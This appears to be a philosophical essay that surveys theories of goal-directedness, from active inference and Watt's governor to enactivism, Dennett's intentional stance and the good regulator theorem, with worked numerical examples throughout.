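Even if every organism must keep its variational free energy low to survive, it does not follow that any organism scores its plans by expected free energy (*G*). *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) stresses that the two are different kinds of quantity despite their similar formulas. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that existing methods usually minimise expected free energy with special search procedures, although under the free energy principle plans should come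 from inference itself.

### How far ahead a system looks

Beni and Friston use this difference to grade goal-directedness. A cup of tea cools towards room temperature at a rate that depends only on the present temperature difference. One can call this goal-directed in a very basic sense, but explaining it does not require crediting the tea with expectations. A person who adds cold milk to the tea has a model of what the milk will do and of how hot the tea would be without it. She may also take a careful sip first to learn the temperature, at the risk of scalding her tongue. Beni and Friston propose that goal-directedness in the fuller sense depends on the *temporal depth* of a system's model, meaning how far it reaches into the future and whether it covers the results of actions the system might not take. On this view, people can have goals but the weather cannot. Neither can evolution,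 because natural selection does not model the consequences of its alternatives.

Krupnik describes a similar progression in organisms. In bacteria, signals from the receptors pass directly to the molecular motor, so a bacterium cannot delay its response. A honeybee can watch another bee's whole dance before flying to the food, which gives it time to learn where to go.

Temporal depth seems to distinguish the tea drinker from the tea, but some systems without it may still have goals in the fuller sense. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) describes AICON, a robot control method with an explicit goal function, which corresponds to the preferences in active inference. AICON takes the action that improves the robot's position fastest according to its present estimates. It never predicts future observations, but its goal is as definite as a planner's.

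Depth is also hard to infer from behaviour. If shortening days raise an animal's target for stored energy, the animal will eat in autumn for a need that is months away, without any model of winter. Applying the measure therefore requires knowing what is going on inside the animal. Beni and Friston's examples mostly separate systems that model the consequences of their actions from those that do not, and are of little help in comparing two animals that both plan.

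### Expecting and wanting

Several critics complain that active inference merges belief and desire, which many philosophers, following David Hume, treat as different kinds of state. People can have either without the other, as when they expect rain on holiday or want to win the lottery. Krupnik reports a version of this objection by Colin Klein, who asks why an agent that predicts one state and finds itself in another should act rather than simply update its prediction.

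Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the theory's mathematics contains no term for desire. The worked example suggests a reply in their favour. If the animal rests, it expects to be hungry with a probability of 0.7, but its preferred probability of hunger is still 0.1. Both are probabilities, but the animal should revise the first in response to evidence and choose a plan that fits the second, which is Millikan's distinction between an inventory and a shopping list.

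Klein's question then becomes why the evidence does not change the 0.1. An animal that has gone hungry on 70 of the last 100 days ought to expect more hunger, and if its preferences were ordinary beliefs, it would soon stop minding. Krupnik discusses one answer, that some expectations are "first priors", which are innate and tied to the bodily states typical of the species. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark propose more generally that goals are predictions with high precision, which may be innate or come from habit or other people. They add that the order of priority among goals is not fixed, and give hunger strikers as an example.

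These answers account for desire by exempting some expectations from the usual rules of belief. This is reasonable, but an expectation that evidence cannot change, and that the agent acts to fulfil, is effectively a desire. The objection is stronger against the account of movement, where a single prediction of a raised leg has to both describe where the leg is and specify where to put it, and only the weighting of the signals separates the two roles.

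### The dark room

One objection to the idea that organisms avoid surprise is that they would then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, whereas animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

Friston replies that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. A constant dark signal never varies, so it has zero entropy, a measure of unpredictability. But if a creature's model assigns total darkness a probability of only 0.02, every moment in the room has a surprisal of 3.9, and the creature will leave. Some cave animals do live in the dark, and their models presumably lead them to expect it. The earlier example gives the same result based on hunger instead of light. If staying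 in the room means certain hunger, the risk of staying is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, more than twice the risk of resting.

Thornton objects that the reply allows too many kinds of behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears in the corner of the image, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen its edge, another does nothing, and a third wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark answers that natural selection would eliminate most such robots, and Friston that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark is not satisfied with Friston's answer, because a single wood supports many species that live in quite different ways.

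I think Thornton is right about the principle on its own, though his robots do not refute a theory that also specifies the model.

 What sends an animal out of the room is its particular set of expectations, and the principle does not say where those come from.

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the problem by pointing out that people dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters, and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply that an agent minimising expected free energy will be curious, because it gains by resolving uncertainty. They add that this curiosity follows from the mathematics once the agent plans over a sequence of steps, so it need not be added as a separate assumption.

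Van de Cruys and colleagues appeal instead to optimism, arguing that people predict full stomachs and good company and act to make these predictions true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be "optimistic" in the same sense, since it also expects to end up in its characteristic state. Curiosity is the better reply because it rules out some behaviour, such as continuing to ride a rollercoaster with nothing left to learn from it and no other preference for riding it. Klein also points out that a theory can fit everything people do and still be wrong about how motivation works in the brain, which applies to both replies.

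### Particles that look as if they plan

Klein's point leads to a more basic doubt about whether the mathematics describes anything inside the agent. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that self-organising particles "will appear to minimise expected free energy", and a "particle" in this sense can be any system that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In the dark-room conversation, Friston compares his principle to the principle of least action in physics, which applies to the path of a planet. The planet does not calculate its path. Thornton wonders whether Friston has mistaken a formula for measuring things for a property of the world. If the formula fits anything that lasts, its fitting an animal is no evidence that the animal contains a preferred distribution or compares anything with it. (An observer might still find it useful to describe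 the animal as if it had such beliefs.)

Beni and Friston answer that planners are a special case because their models include their own actions and the expected free energy (*G*) of those actions. This is true of some computer programs. The simulated agent in *Normative active inference* (2025) stores a set of preferences, calculates *G* for every available plan, and converts the results into probabilities of choosing each plan. Changing the stored preferences would change what the agent does.

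Whether animals work like this is an empirical question, and supporters of active inference disagree about how to read the theory. *A tale of two densities* argues that much of the literature has confused active inference with theories centred on prediction in the brain, and so has misrepresented its generative models. Seth and colleagues think that behaviour can distinguish between versions of free energy. It may, but an agent that compared expected values and added a bonus for information could make the same choices as one that computed a deviation.

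A variant of the devaluation experiment could at least separate a forecast from a response to a marker. Suppose a rat has learned that a smell comes before a sugary meal, and releases insulin when it detects the smell. The experimenter then serves the same meal several times without the sugar or the smell. If the rat releases less insulin the next time it detects the smell, before eating anything, it must have combined the two lessons into a forecast of how much sugar was coming. Another experiment would have to test whether the rat compared that forecast with a level it preferred.

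## Goal-directedness without a represented gap

Some theorists deny that an agent has to represent a gap, present or forecast, in order to close it. Their standard example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century, which kept their speed steady while the load and the boiler pressure varied. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. A linkage joins the arms to the throttle valve. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the valve and reduces the supply of steam. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

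The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that minds may have more in common with this governor than with a digital computer. He compared it with an imaginary governor that does the same job by calculation. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, sets out the steps it would follow:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare the actual speed with the desired speed.
3. If there is no discrepancy, return to step 1. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
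4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

*Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) lists six parts this device would need, including a speedometer, a part that calculates the discrepancy and an executive that keeps the steps in order. In Watt's governor, the arms, the valve and the engine all affect each other continuously rather than in steps.

### How the arms settle

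Van Gelder describes the arms with an equation of motion:

*d*²θ/*dt*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*(*d*θ/*dt*)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine and *n* is the gearing, so *n*ω is the speed of the spindle. The three terms are the outward effect of the spin, the pull of gravity (*g*) on arms of length *l*, and the friction (*r*) at the hinges.

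The first two terms balance when cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²), and the arms come to rest at that angle. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44° when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60° when it turns 60 times. Below about 42 turns a minute, they hang straight down.

This equation takes the engine's speed as given. In a second equation, the speed depends on the valve, and therefore on the arms. Wheeler calls this *dynamical coupling*, meaning that the state of each system determines how the other will change. Neither equation needs a term for the desired speed.

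Suppose the spindle normally turns 60 times a minute, and then the engine has to drive more machinery. The engine needs more steam, but the valve stays further open only if the arms stay lower, and the arms stay lower only if the engine runs more slowly. The spindle might therefore settle at 55 turns a minute, with the arms at about 54°. Proportional control always leaves a shortfall like this. The imaginary governor would detect the shortfall and keep moving the valve until the spindle was back at 60 turns a minute.

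### Do the arms represent speed?

Van Gelder denies that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He points out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations, and that a correlation between angle and speed alone would not make one represent the other. The correlation is also imperfect, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing, which is when the governor matters most. His main argument is that the angle and the speed determine each other at every moment, and he considers this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture.

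Bechtel replies that the angle represents the speed because the valve uses it in place of the speed. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can pass on. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, but thinks that this use makes the angle a representation. He does not think the lag matters, since in Millikan's theory a representation can be wrong most of the time. He sees no problem with the coupling either, because one thing can stand in for another that it also affects.

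Anthony Chemero asked in 2000 what talk of representation adds, given that the equations already explain how the governor works. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, endorses an answer by Karsten Nielsen, who draws on Millikan's idea that a signal's content depends on its consumer, here the valve. Nielsen solves the equation of motion for the engine's speed:

ω = (1/*n*) √[(*d*²θ/*dt*² + (*g*/*l*) sin θ + *r*(*d*θ/*dt*)) / (cos θ sin θ)]

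The angle alone does not determine the speed, because arms at 60°, for example, could be steady, rising or falling. If *r* is 2 and the arms are moving at a constant 57° a second, the spindle turns about 63 times a minute when they are rising and 56 when they are falling. But the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together give the exact speed. Nielsen concludes that the equation describes how the arms represent speed, so the dynamical and representational accounts are not rivals.

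This is a neat answer to van Gelder's point about the lag, but it relies on information that the valve does not use. A rigid linkage transmits only the angle of the arms, so the amount of steam that enters at any moment does not depend on how fast the arms are moving. If content depends on what the consumer uses, the engine's exact speed is not part of the content, even though someone could calculate it by solving the equation.

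Being useful in this way may also not be enough to make something a representation. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, describes an example from the philosopher William Ramsey. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, and gunsmiths put it there because it does, yet it doesn't represent the trigger. Bechtel could reply that the governor's arms, unlike the pin, take many positions and that the valve responds differently to each, but it is not clear why this difference would make the arms a representation rather than just a link in a causal chain. Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel disagree because they have different conceptions of representation, which seems right, since they agree about how the governor works.

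### The missing difference

Even if the arms represent the engine's speed, it doesn't follow that anything represents the gap between that speed and the desired one. Suppose an engineer adjusts the linkage so that, with the same load, the spindle settles at 50 turns a minute instead of 60. At 55 turns a minute, the arms are at about 54° both before and after the adjustment, although the engine is too slow before it and too fast after it. The angle therefore varies with the speed and not with the gap.

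The valve's opening varies with the gap. Before the adjustment, the valve at 55 turns a minute was open wider than the load required, and afterwards it is narrower. But the valve itself makes the correction. The governor has no earlier stage that stores the difference before acting on it, and the desired speed is recorded only in the linkage's setting. One could call the valve's opening an error signal, but it would be harder to argue that it describes a deviation, because nothing uses it as a description. Bechtel may therefore be right about speed, and van Gelder right that a system can correct a gap without representing it.

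The governor shows that one kind of correction is possible, but not that people correct themselves in the same way. In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) objects that the governor cannot play the role for dynamical theories that the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, plays for computational ones. Mathematicians can prove which devices are equivalent to a Turing machine, but nobody has defined what makes a brain relevantly similar to a governor. Eliasmith also notes that van Gelder allows for representations in dynamical models of thought, for instance as *attractors*, states towards which a system tends to move. Some philosophers have approached the question of whether people correct themselves as the governor does by describing what skilled action is like.

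### Skill and felt tension

The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that a skilled person's task "elicits the necessary movements from him by a sort of remote attraction", without the person calculating how to move. Barandiaran and Rama quote this passage in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*.

Hubert Dreyfus developed this idea in *Intelligence Without Representation* (2002). Someone looking at a large painting moves back if they are too close to take it in and forward if they are losing the detail, until it looks right. A good tennis player feels a tension when her stroke starts to go wrong, and moves in a way that relieves it. Dreyfus argues that neither needs to know the best position in advance. He borrows Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of the film responds to the forces on it, although nothing in the bubble specifies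 a sphere.

Erik Rietveld calls the tension *directed discontent*. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, an architect sees that a door is too low. The architect immediately wants it higher, but may not be able to say how high until somebody raises it to a height that looks right.

In these accounts, the agent doesn't need a picture of the end state but must still sense a deviation. The tennis player has to feel that something is wrong, and the architect also feels in which direction. The soap bubble is a poor comparison in this respect, because no part of it registers that it is not yet round.

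The feeling may even represent the deviation. A player who has learned a bad grip feels comfortable with it and awkward when a coach corrects it. If the awkward feeling means that the corrected grip is wrong, the feeling is mistaken, and a state that can be mistaken has content. Dreyfus could reply that the feeling only reflects what the player is used to, and that the coach is applying a different standard.

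A bigger limitation is that what an action feels like is weak evidence about how the nervous system produces it. Dreyfus's descriptions make it plausible that experts don't consciously picture their goal. But people in Powers's tracking experiments could hold a cursor steady without thinking about a number, and they behaved as if they had a reference level. The tennis player might have one too, without being aware of it.

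### Staying alive

The descriptions of skill do not explain why it is better for an agent to relieve a tension than to put up with it. Enactive theorists look for the answer in a living thing's need to keep rebuilding itself to survive. However, self-maintenance alone is not enough to explain this. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing different when the wax is about to run out.

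In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed that an organism also needs *adaptivity*. When an adaptive organism is close enough to the limit of what it can survive, it distinguishes tendencies that take it towards the limit from those that take it away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. Suppose a cell dies if its energy falls below 20 units. Two such cells have 25 units, but one is losing a unit a minute and the other is gaining one. If both behaved the same way because both had 25 units, they would not be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense.

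This requires detecting something, because the two cells can behave differently only if some state inside them changes with the direction their energy is heading. The state need not vary with the distance from an ideal level, and there may be no ideal level. A cell could be adaptive at 25 units and not respond to changes between 60 and 90. It could also use a marker, such as a fall in the sugar outside, which usually comes before a fall in its own energy.

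Di Paolo's requirement therefore replaces the gap between the actual state and the best one with a trend towards the edge of the viable range. It works well for hunger and overheating but is less helpful with the architect's door, since a low doorway does not threaten anyone's survival.

### Goals as attractors

Xabier Barandiaran and Tiago Rama try to extend the enactive account to such goals by treating habits as if they were alive. Each time someone carries out a habit, they strengthen the nerves and muscles that support it. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But a person has many habits that depend on one another, and Barandiaran and Rama think that together these form an identity that can flourish or fall apart, as a body can.

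Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as an attractor in this web. A ball rolling over hilly ground tends to end up in a valley, usually even if something nudges it on the way. If the ground is an elastic sheet, the ball also changes the slopes as it rolls. They compare the agent to the whole changing landscape rather than to the ball, which merely undergoes the forces on it.

They point out a serious objection to equating goals with attractors. A system can only end up at an attractor, so if every attractor were a goal, every system would succeed. Someone who fell into a ditch on the way to the shops would have achieved the goal of being there. Since every organism eventually dies, death would be the main goal of life. Another problem is that people stop pursuing a goal when they reach it, whereas a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley stays there.

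Barandiaran and Rama's first reply is that goals are *transient* attractors, which disappear once the agent has reached them and make way for others. This deals with the second problem but not with the first, because a ditch could be a transient attractor too. They therefore add three conditions on the whole course of a behaviour:

1. Initiation: the goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a €50 note on the pavement was not walking towards it, although bending down to pick it up is goal-directed.
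2. Modulated execution: the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances, such as a gust of wind, and to switch to another method if something blocks the first.
3. Meaningful termination: success must lead on to something else, and failure must have suitable consequences. The agent may adjust what it did, try a different method or give up and turn to another goal. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle for ever does none of these.

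The third condition depends on goals being nested. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can get the drink in several ways. When the fridge and the pantry have none, she tries a shop and then a café. If the café had none either, she would have to give up on ginger ale and find another way to enjoy the party. Failure at each level changes what she does at the level above.

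Barandiaran and Rama say that the possible outcomes must somehow be implicit in the guest's action, but they leave open whether to describe them as dispositions, representations or something else. They also require "a sensitivity to the degree of approximation" to the goal, which must regulate the behaviour from beginning to end. This requirement is stronger than Di Paolo's, because his cell has to register only that it is heading for trouble, while their guest has to be sensitive to how far she is from getting her drink. So they reject the stored target and the comparator but keep the detection of deviations.

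### Reaching for the wrong box

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the *A-not-B error*, a mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it there, at least three times in a row. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby searches at A again. Jean Piaget, who discovered the error, thought that babies of this age did not yet fully understand that hidden objects continue to exist where someone has put them.

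Esther Thelen and Linda Smith explained the error as a conflict between two attractors. The earlier reaches leave a motor memory that pulls the baby towards A, while seeing the toy hidden leaves a short-term memory that pulls the baby towards B but fades. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each earlier reach adds 1 to the pull of A, and that the pull of B starts at 6 and halves every three seconds. After three reaches to A and a delay of six seconds, A has a pull of 3 and B has a pull of 1.5, so the baby reaches to A. After only one reach to A and the same delay, A would have a pull of 1, so the baby would reach to B.

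The evidence fits this explanation quite well. The error becomes more common after more trials at A and, up to a point, after longer delays. Babies make it less often if they sit for the A trials and stand for the B trials, a change that should not matter if they simply lack a concept. They also don't reliably make the error when they only have to look for the toy, and some look at B while reaching for A.

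On Barandiaran and Rama's account, the baby's search is goal-directed even when it fails. The baby sets out to get the toy and can adjust on the way, since babies redirect their movements when an experimenter shifts the target. After searching in the wrong place, babies look at the adults around them more, which suggests they expected to find something. Some correct themselves on later trials. The error is a lack of coordination between reaching, looking and the larger goal of getting the toy.

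The account needs more evidence on termination than is available. Barandiaran and Rama found few records of what babies do immediately after the mistake, because experimenters usually start a new trial. Psychologists told them privately that some babies go straight on to search at B. Records of this would be good evidence that the babies were after the toy all along, and would be easy to collect.

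The case also shows how heavily the reply to the no-failure objection depends on the nesting of goals. The baby's hand was heading for A and reached it, so the reach would be a success if the attractor at A alone determined the goal. It is a failure only because the baby also had the goal of getting the toy, and the evidence for that goal is what else the baby does or would do.

This is a reasonable answer, but a critic can raise the same objection to it. Looking at an adult after a search that turns up no toy is also just the next state of the system. Calling it a response to failure requires a standard by which finding no toy was worse than finding it, and attractors don't supply one, however many there are.

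### Direction from outside

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea think that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a *field*, a larger structure that surrounds it. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food is inside a cloud of sugar that gets denser towards the source. If something knocks the bacterium off course, it is still inside the cloud, which guides it back from its new position. The bacterium needs machinery to respond to the sugar, but it does not need to contain any information about where the food is.

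The field theory explains how an agent can return to its course without representing the destination or the gap. The agent only has to detect how the field changes around it. The theory also applies to embryos, in which concentrations of certain chemicals guide cells to their places.

The theory of markers suggests the reply that a field has no direction for an organism until the organism responds to it in a particular way. When the worms that Hill and colleagues describe learn to avoid a smell that used to attract them, they reverse direction in an unchanged field, so the difference must lie in the worms. Babcock and McShea could say that a worm's internal state determines how it uses the field. But then that state explains which way the worm wants to go, even though the field still explains how it finds its way.

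Fields don't explain failure either. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. Near a town, they may crawl towards the street lights and die. They follow the field of light as accurately as any other hatchlings, so a theory that defines their goal by the field alone can't explain why this is a mistake.

### Self-maintenance or history

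The missing standard could come from the organism's past or from its present needs. According to selected-effect theories, a hatchling that crawls towards a street light has gone wrong because crawling towards light spread by getting hatchlings to the sea. Barandiaran and Rama look instead to how a system's parts depend on each other now. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood at a suitable rate because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body rely on it. Their theory has the advantage that Swampman, who has no evolutionary history, would have working organs, and norms for them, as soon as he came into existence.

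The two theories usually agree about hearts, but they disagree when an animal does something that harms it. Pacific salmon swim back to the stream where they hatched, spawn there and die within weeks. The selection theory easily explains why a salmon that doesn't reach the stream has failed, since its ancestors reproduced by getting there. The self-maintenance theory seems to give the opposite result, because the journey destroys both the salmon's body and its web of habits. An enactive theorist could say that the self-maintaining system is the population, not the individual fish. But a population maintains itself through reproduction over generations, so this reply relies heavily on the selection theory.

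People sacrifice themselves for reasons that selection does not explain so directly. Suppose a teacher goes back into a burning school for an unrelated pupil. Barandiaran and Rama allow for identities such as being a teacher or a parent, and they could say that leaving the pupil behind would go against the teacher's identity. That plausibly describes why someone might go back, but a teacher who dies in the fire has not maintained any identity. If the standard is only that an action should be consistent with who the agent already is, it no longer comes from the agent's need to maintain itself, which was supposed to give the standard its force.

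A newly learned goal is a problem for both theories. Suppose a woman who has never juggled decides to keep three balls in the air for a minute, and drops one after four seconds. She has failed, although none of her ancestors juggled and she has no earlier successes that could have given the attempt a function. Millikan can reply that the capacity to form intentions has the evolved function of producing states that guide people to fulfil them, and that each new intention inherits this function. This reply correctly makes the failure depend on the content of the intention.

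Barandiaran and Rama's theory does not require a history, so it can apply to the juggler from her first throw. But her self-maintenance doesn't determine what counts as success. If she drops a ball, her friends may enjoy it so much that it helps her social life more than a perfect minute of juggling would have. She has still failed to do what she was trying to do, and she can tell because the ball is on the floor.

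## Goals ascribed from outside, by behaviour or by formal model

An onlooker can tell what a juggler is trying to do without knowing anything about her nervous system or her ancestors. She picks up a dropped ball and starts again, and if a friend bumps her elbow she adjusts her next throw. In the mid-twentieth century several philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by such patterns of behaviour. *Persistence* is the tendency to get back on course for a goal after a disturbance, as when a student on her way to a lecture stops to greet a friend and then walks on. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes, as when the student can get to the lecture from the dining hall as well as from her room. Neither definition includes an error signal. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) stressed flexible behaviour, Richard Braithwaite (1953) stressed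 plasticity, and Ernest Nagel required both persistence and plasticity.

### Measuring the two properties

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn both properties into numbers. Their measure of persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go towards the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. On a line *R* is 0.5, so something that makes 52 of its 100 moves towards the goal has a persistence of 0.04. Plasticity is 1/*S*, where *S* is the extra distance travelled for each extra unit of starting distance. If starting 1 cm further away adds 2 cm to the path, plasticity is 0.5. Something that always went straight to its goal would score 1 on both measures.

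Lee and McShea applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel. To measure plasticity they needed a goal, so they picked an arbitrary line across the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 for that line and 0.50 for a second line further up the gradient. Both plasticity figures include only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, so they may overstate the bacteria's plasticity.

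In a second experiment, one person searched 40 times with a fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. His persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances and was clearly higher within about 10 cm of the source, where he could feel the warmth. His plasticity was only 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against comparing him with the bacteria, because the tasks were so different. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

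Outside the range of the warmth, the person still moved towards the source more often than he would have by chance. Lee and McShea think this happened because he kept away from the edges of the plate, where there was less left to explore. An agent can therefore approach a goal fairly persistently without detecting how far away the goal is.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl of thick oil would sink straight to the bottom from any point on the side, and would score 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea accept that these scores cannot be used to determine whether something has a goal. The marble is an old problem for definitions based on persistence and plasticity, and Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* traces Nagel's attempts to solve it.

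Nagel replied that a goal-directed system depends on variables that are independent of one another except for the connections the system itself creates. His example was Watt's governor. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any angle of the arms, so the linkage makes them correspond, not a law of nature. In the bowl, by contrast, the marble's position determines, through gravity alone, the force that pushes it back.

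Bedau objects that the bowl connects the marble's position to the restoring force, just as the linkage does, because if someone smashes the bowl, the marble's position no longer produces a force towards the old resting place. Requiring more complexity doesn't help either, since a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two independent restoring forces but no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

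Bedau proposes that goal-directed behaviour must be good for something that has interests. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The physics is the same as before, but the marble now belongs to a goal-directed system because its movements help the animal stay upright. If he is right, observing a system's movements is not enough to establish that it has a goal. His condition is hard to apply to particular goals, though. A man who spends ten years digging for treasure that was never there has a goal, even if the digging benefits nobody. Bedau could say that the ability to search usually benefits people, but the goal would then depend on the man's general abilities rather than on the value of this search.

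### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone predicting a chess computer's next move could in principle calculate what its circuits will do (the *physical stance*) or rely on knowing how its makers designed it to work (the *design stance*). They could also assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what a rational player would do in its position. This is the *intentional stance*, and it is often the only practical one. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this stance predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever is going on inside it, and he applies the stance even to thermostats.

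The marble is less of a problem for this view, because attributing a desire to it makes its path no easier to predict. Bedau also objects to theories that make goals depend on human interest, because undiscovered animals have goals and caring where a marble ends up does not give it one. Dennett can accept both points. The intentional stance would work on an undiscovered animal if anyone tried it, and caring about a marble does not improve anyone's predictions.

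An observer often can't tell which beliefs or goals to attribute to a system. A simple thermostat connected to a different sensor could regulate a car's speed or the water level in a tank, so little about the device itself makes its "belief" one about temperature. Dennett points out that fewer attributions fit a system with richer senses and more varied behaviour, because fewer surroundings would suit it.

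Laurent Orseau, Shane Legg and a colleague made the comparison between stances more precise. For each path through a simple simulated world, they weighed explanations that treat the mover as a device following a rule against explanations that give it beliefs and a reward to pursue, favouring simpler explanations of either kind. Their method classified running in circles as the behaviour of a device and heading straight for a particular zone as the behaviour of an agent, although a device could also contain a rule that sends it straight to that zone. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it stores information about a goal or only appears to have one. Dennett would not need the results of such tests to attribute a goal, as long as his predictions kept succeeding.

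### Must a good regulator be a model?

Some theorems appear to show that successful behaviour requires something particular inside the system. The most famous is in Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). They consider a regulator whose responses combine with the states of another system to produce outcomes. They count regulation as good when it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

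Suppose an unheated room would be at 5 °C on cold mornings, 10 °C on mild ones and 15 °C on warm ones. A heater that adds 15, 10 and 5 degrees respectively keeps the room at 20 °C every day. If it sometimes added only 10 degrees on cold mornings, the room's temperature would be less predictable. A regulator that produces two different outcomes from the same state can make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. If two responses to a state have the same outcome, a regulator that uses only one of them is simpler. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this correspondence a model of the system. They infer that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment.

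As Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the proof supports only the weaker conclusion that the regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response. A heater wired to an outdoor thermometer could respond correctly to all three kinds of morning without working out anything. The theorem also does not cover regulators that succeed but are needlessly complicated. It includes no target from which the room could deviate and measures only predictability, so a heater that kept the room at exactly 40 °C every day would be as good as one that kept it at 20 °C.

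Wentworth's modified theorem does imply a model inside the regulator. It applies to a regulator that must store a summary of its observations before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that still allows the best response to each must preserve the probabilities of the system's possible states. This summary is a model in a more ordinary sense, but it models the system rather than a deviation from a target.

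### The internal model principle

Engineers have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to linear systems whose properties stay constant over time, and to disturbances of a known type, such as constant ones. Francis and Wonham proved that if a controller brings the error to zero, and would still do so if the system's properties were slightly different, it must use feedback from the variable it regulates and contain a part that can generate signals of the same type as the disturbance.

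The heater with integral control, for example, keeps a running total of past errors that can match a constant loss of heat. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a smooth daily cycle, a controller would need a part that can oscillate with the same period.

The internal model principle comes closer than Conant and Ashby's theorem to proving that a regulator must detect deviations, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the error is brought to exactly zero, so it does not apply to proportional control, which leaves a permanent error. A perfectly calibrated feedforward heater could remove the error without any feedback, until a draughty window changed how fast the room lost heat. An animal that only has to stay within a viable range may never need to bring an error to exactly zero. Wikipedia presents the principle as the good regulator theorem for systems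 described by ordinary differential equations, but the two use "model" differently, since the heater's running total of the error models the disturbance rather than the room.

### A theorem about what an observer can say

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) avoid such assumptions by redefining what it means to have a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

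Their framework divides the world into an agent and an environment. At each step the agent acts according to its current state, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. The observer chooses a *good set*, *G*, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success.

An example is a thermostat with two states, heating and idle. The room warms by 1 °C every ten minutes while the thermostat is heating and cools at the same rate while it is idle. The thermostat starts heating when its sensor reads 20 °C or less, goes idle when the sensor reads 24 °C or more, and otherwise stays in its current state. The observer decides that any temperature from 19 to 25 °C is good, in either state. For simplicity, all temperatures are whole numbers.

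The thermostat and room can start in the good set and still leave it. If the thermostat is heating at 25 °C, the room will be at 26 °C ten minutes later, and if it is idle at 19 °C, the room will drop to 18 °C. The other combinations in the good set form a *regulating set*, *R*, which is a non-empty part of the good set that the thermostat and room never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if such a set exists.

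The observer can now read off a belief and a goal for each state *x* of the thermostat. The belief, ψ(*x*), is the set of temperatures that the regulating set allows with that state. The goal, φ(*x*), is the set that the good set allows:

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

φ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *G*}

| State of the thermostat | Belief: the room is at | Goal: the room should be at |
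|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19 to 24 °C | 19 to 25 °C |
| Idle | 20 to 25 °C | 19 to 25 °C |

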